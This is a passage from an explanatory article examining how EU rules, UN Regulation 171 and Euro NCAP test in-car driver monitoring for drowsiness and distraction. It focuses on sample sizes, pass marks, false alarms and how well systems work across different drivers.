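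There is no limit on false alarms, only a general duty to minimise errors, so a system that beeped every few minutes would catch every drowsy event and meet both pass marks. The results exclude drivers who stay alert throughout because they have no drowsy event to catch or miss, so false alarms during their drives don't count.

The regulation is stricter about reporting. The carmaker can't drop an inconvenient participant who produced a valid event, and it must give every participant's results to the laboratory that checks the application, though it doesn't have to publish them. The participants must match the people the vehicle is aimed at, but the example given is simply that they hold the right licence. It is unclear whether someone whose recordings helped to train the system counts as "involved in the development". If not, the system could have been trained on recordings of all ten participants.

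The laboratory also runs its own test, following a protocol that the carmaker supplies. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the laboratory may repeat a failed test up to twice. Passing shows that the warning works but doesn't show that it works for different people.

The European Commission says it set the marks at a realistic level because drowsiness affects people differently and the technology is immature. It also requires the system to analyse the driving itself, such as steering or lane position, and allows measurements of the driver's body only as a supplement. This provides a fallback when a camera can't read the face. If something blocks a sensor for more than a moment, the car must display a failure warning.

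#### Distraction warnings

For distraction, the European Commission requires a spot check with at least one test driver. By default, this driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Their eyes must be within 10 centimetres forwards or backwards, and 5 centimetres up or down, of where the car's designers assume they will be. These conditions should make the driver easy for a camera to read, though the carmaker may choose to allow drivers outside these limits.

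The driver looks at up to 14 places, such as each knee, the gear shifter and the central screen, once at low speed and once at 50 to 65 km/h. If the system doesn't warn in time, the laboratory repeats that glance up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses all three. A system that catches each glance 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 28 checks about 80% of the time. One that catches only 60% of glances would pass about 16% of the time. The test is fairly good at catching a system that performs badly for the test driver, but it provides almost no evidence about other people.

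The carmaker supplies the evidence about other people. It must describe repeated tests with human drivers, give the drivers' number and demographics, and show that the system is effective for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union". The regulation sets no minimum number or pass mark for these tests. The carmaker must also list the system's limitations, with evidence of how they affect performance, and explain how the system can be adjusted in a car adapted for a driver with special needs.

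These rules do little to help drivers whose faces the camera can't read. When the camera temporarily can't make out enough of the face, the carmaker may show a message in the car, but written information is enough. A driver may therefore have to learn from the owner's manual that sunglasses or a hat stop the system from working.

A UN forum adopted regulations on driver distraction and drowsiness at a meeting in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. ALFIE expects the EU's AI Act to make developers test for unequal results between groups, because the Act treats AI safety components in vehicles as high-risk. But the Act as adopted in 2024 applies to vehicles mostly indirectly, by obliging the European Commission to take its requirements into account in future vehicle rules.

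#### Assisted driving

UN Regulation 171, available on EUR-Lex, goes furthest in linking what the car does to whether it can monitor the driver. The system may start to steer and control speed only if it can monitor whether the driver is disengaged, and it must track both the hands and the eyes. If it can't determine where the eyes are pointing, it may use head position instead, which is a poor substitute for drivers who look around mainly by moving their eyes. If it temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking at all, it must not take the car out of its lane.

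After the driver has looked away for five seconds, the car warns them to look at the road. Within three more seconds, it repeats the warning more strongly. If the driver still doesn't respond, then within another five seconds the car tells them to take over, and it starts a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the stronger warning.

If the camera can't read a driver, refusing to assist is safer than assisting without supervision. But some people then pay for a function they can't use, and a carmaker that tested few such people wouldn't know how many. The carmaker documents the monitoring system and demonstrates it to the approval authority, but the monitoring requirements don't specify how many drivers, or what range of drivers, to test.

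In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, called the monitoring rules an improvement on the EU's distraction rules but argued that one element still weakens the package. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would strengthen the monitoring of disengaged drivers.

### Euro NCAP's wider range of drivers

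Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) is the only one of the four to list the kinds of driver for whom a system must work. To earn any points for driver monitoring, a car has to cover the whole of each of these ranges:

- ages from 16–18 to 80, and both sexes;
- heights from a short woman (the 5th percentile) to a tall man (the 95th);
- all six types on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour;
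- eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, measured when the driver is awake and attentive.

The last range addresses false alarms for drivers with narrow eyes. Euro NCAP also tests glances made by turning the head ("owl") separately from those made by moving the eyes ("lizard"), so a system that tracks only head movement loses points.

The system has to keep working if the driver wears clear glasses or a face mask, or has a beard more than 15 centimetres long. It may stop working if the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or heavy eyelash make-up, has a fringe over the eyes, or puts a hand on top of the wheel. If it does stop, it has to tell the driver within ten seconds and keep showing or repeating a visual message. This is much closer to good practice than a note in the manual. As worded, though, the rule requires the message only when the whole system stops working. If the camera can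 no longer track the eyes but still tracks the head, the system counts as "degraded", not "non-functional", so a driver who moves mainly the eyes could lose most of the protection without any message.

The carmaker shows that it meets these requirements in a dossier. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests how many people to include. Its example for distraction has about ten people of different heights, including one very short and one very tall, two people for each pair of skin types, and one person with an eyelid opening of 6 to 8 millimetres. By the formula above, a system that works for the one person tested from a group could still fail for up to 95% of that group. If it works for two people, the limit is 78%. The guidance suggests no number for drowsiness.

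Euro NCAP also suggests detection rates, such as 80% for most long glances away from the road, 60% for phone use and 40% for drowsiness. These are averages across people, and it states that they are not pass marks. An average of 80% among ten people could mean that the system never works for two of them.

Unlike the European Commission, Euro NCAP suggests limits on false alarms in its guidance, including one per 20 hours for each type of distraction and one per 1,000 hours for wrongly treating a driver as unresponsive. The suggested test drives total between 60 and 200 hours. If a system gives no false alarm in T hours, its true rate could still be up to about 3/T per hour. Sixty hours without a false alarm are therefore just enough to support the limit for distraction. Supporting the limit for unresponsive drivers would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, and the result would be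 convincing only if the hours came from many people.

### Checks on cars that people can buy

Euro NCAP's laboratories also test the finished car. Under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver looks at a random half of the places the carmaker claims to cover, wearing one randomly chosen accessory: a cap, a close-fitting hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask. If the camera is behind the steering wheel, the driver also blocks its view with a hand for at least ten seconds to check that the car reports the problem. To test microsleep detection, the driver closes their eyes. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies on the dossier but reserves the right to investigate.

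These are independent tests on production cars, and the random choices make it harder for a carmaker to prepare for them. But the procedure requires only one test driver, whose age, height, skin type and eyelid opening must be within the protocol's ranges. That driver could be a man of average height with wide-open eyes.

Laboratory staff also drive each car on public roads and note every needless warning, such as a distraction alert while they are watching the road. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold the points or take them away. This covers part of what the European drowsiness rules leave out, but the judgement again depends on very few people.

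Other evidence about cars on sale comes from drivers who chose to report their experience, such as the Subaru owners and the Chinese drivers with false sleep alarms. Their reports can't show what share of drivers a system fails, because drivers who have a problem are probably more likely to report their experience than those who don't.
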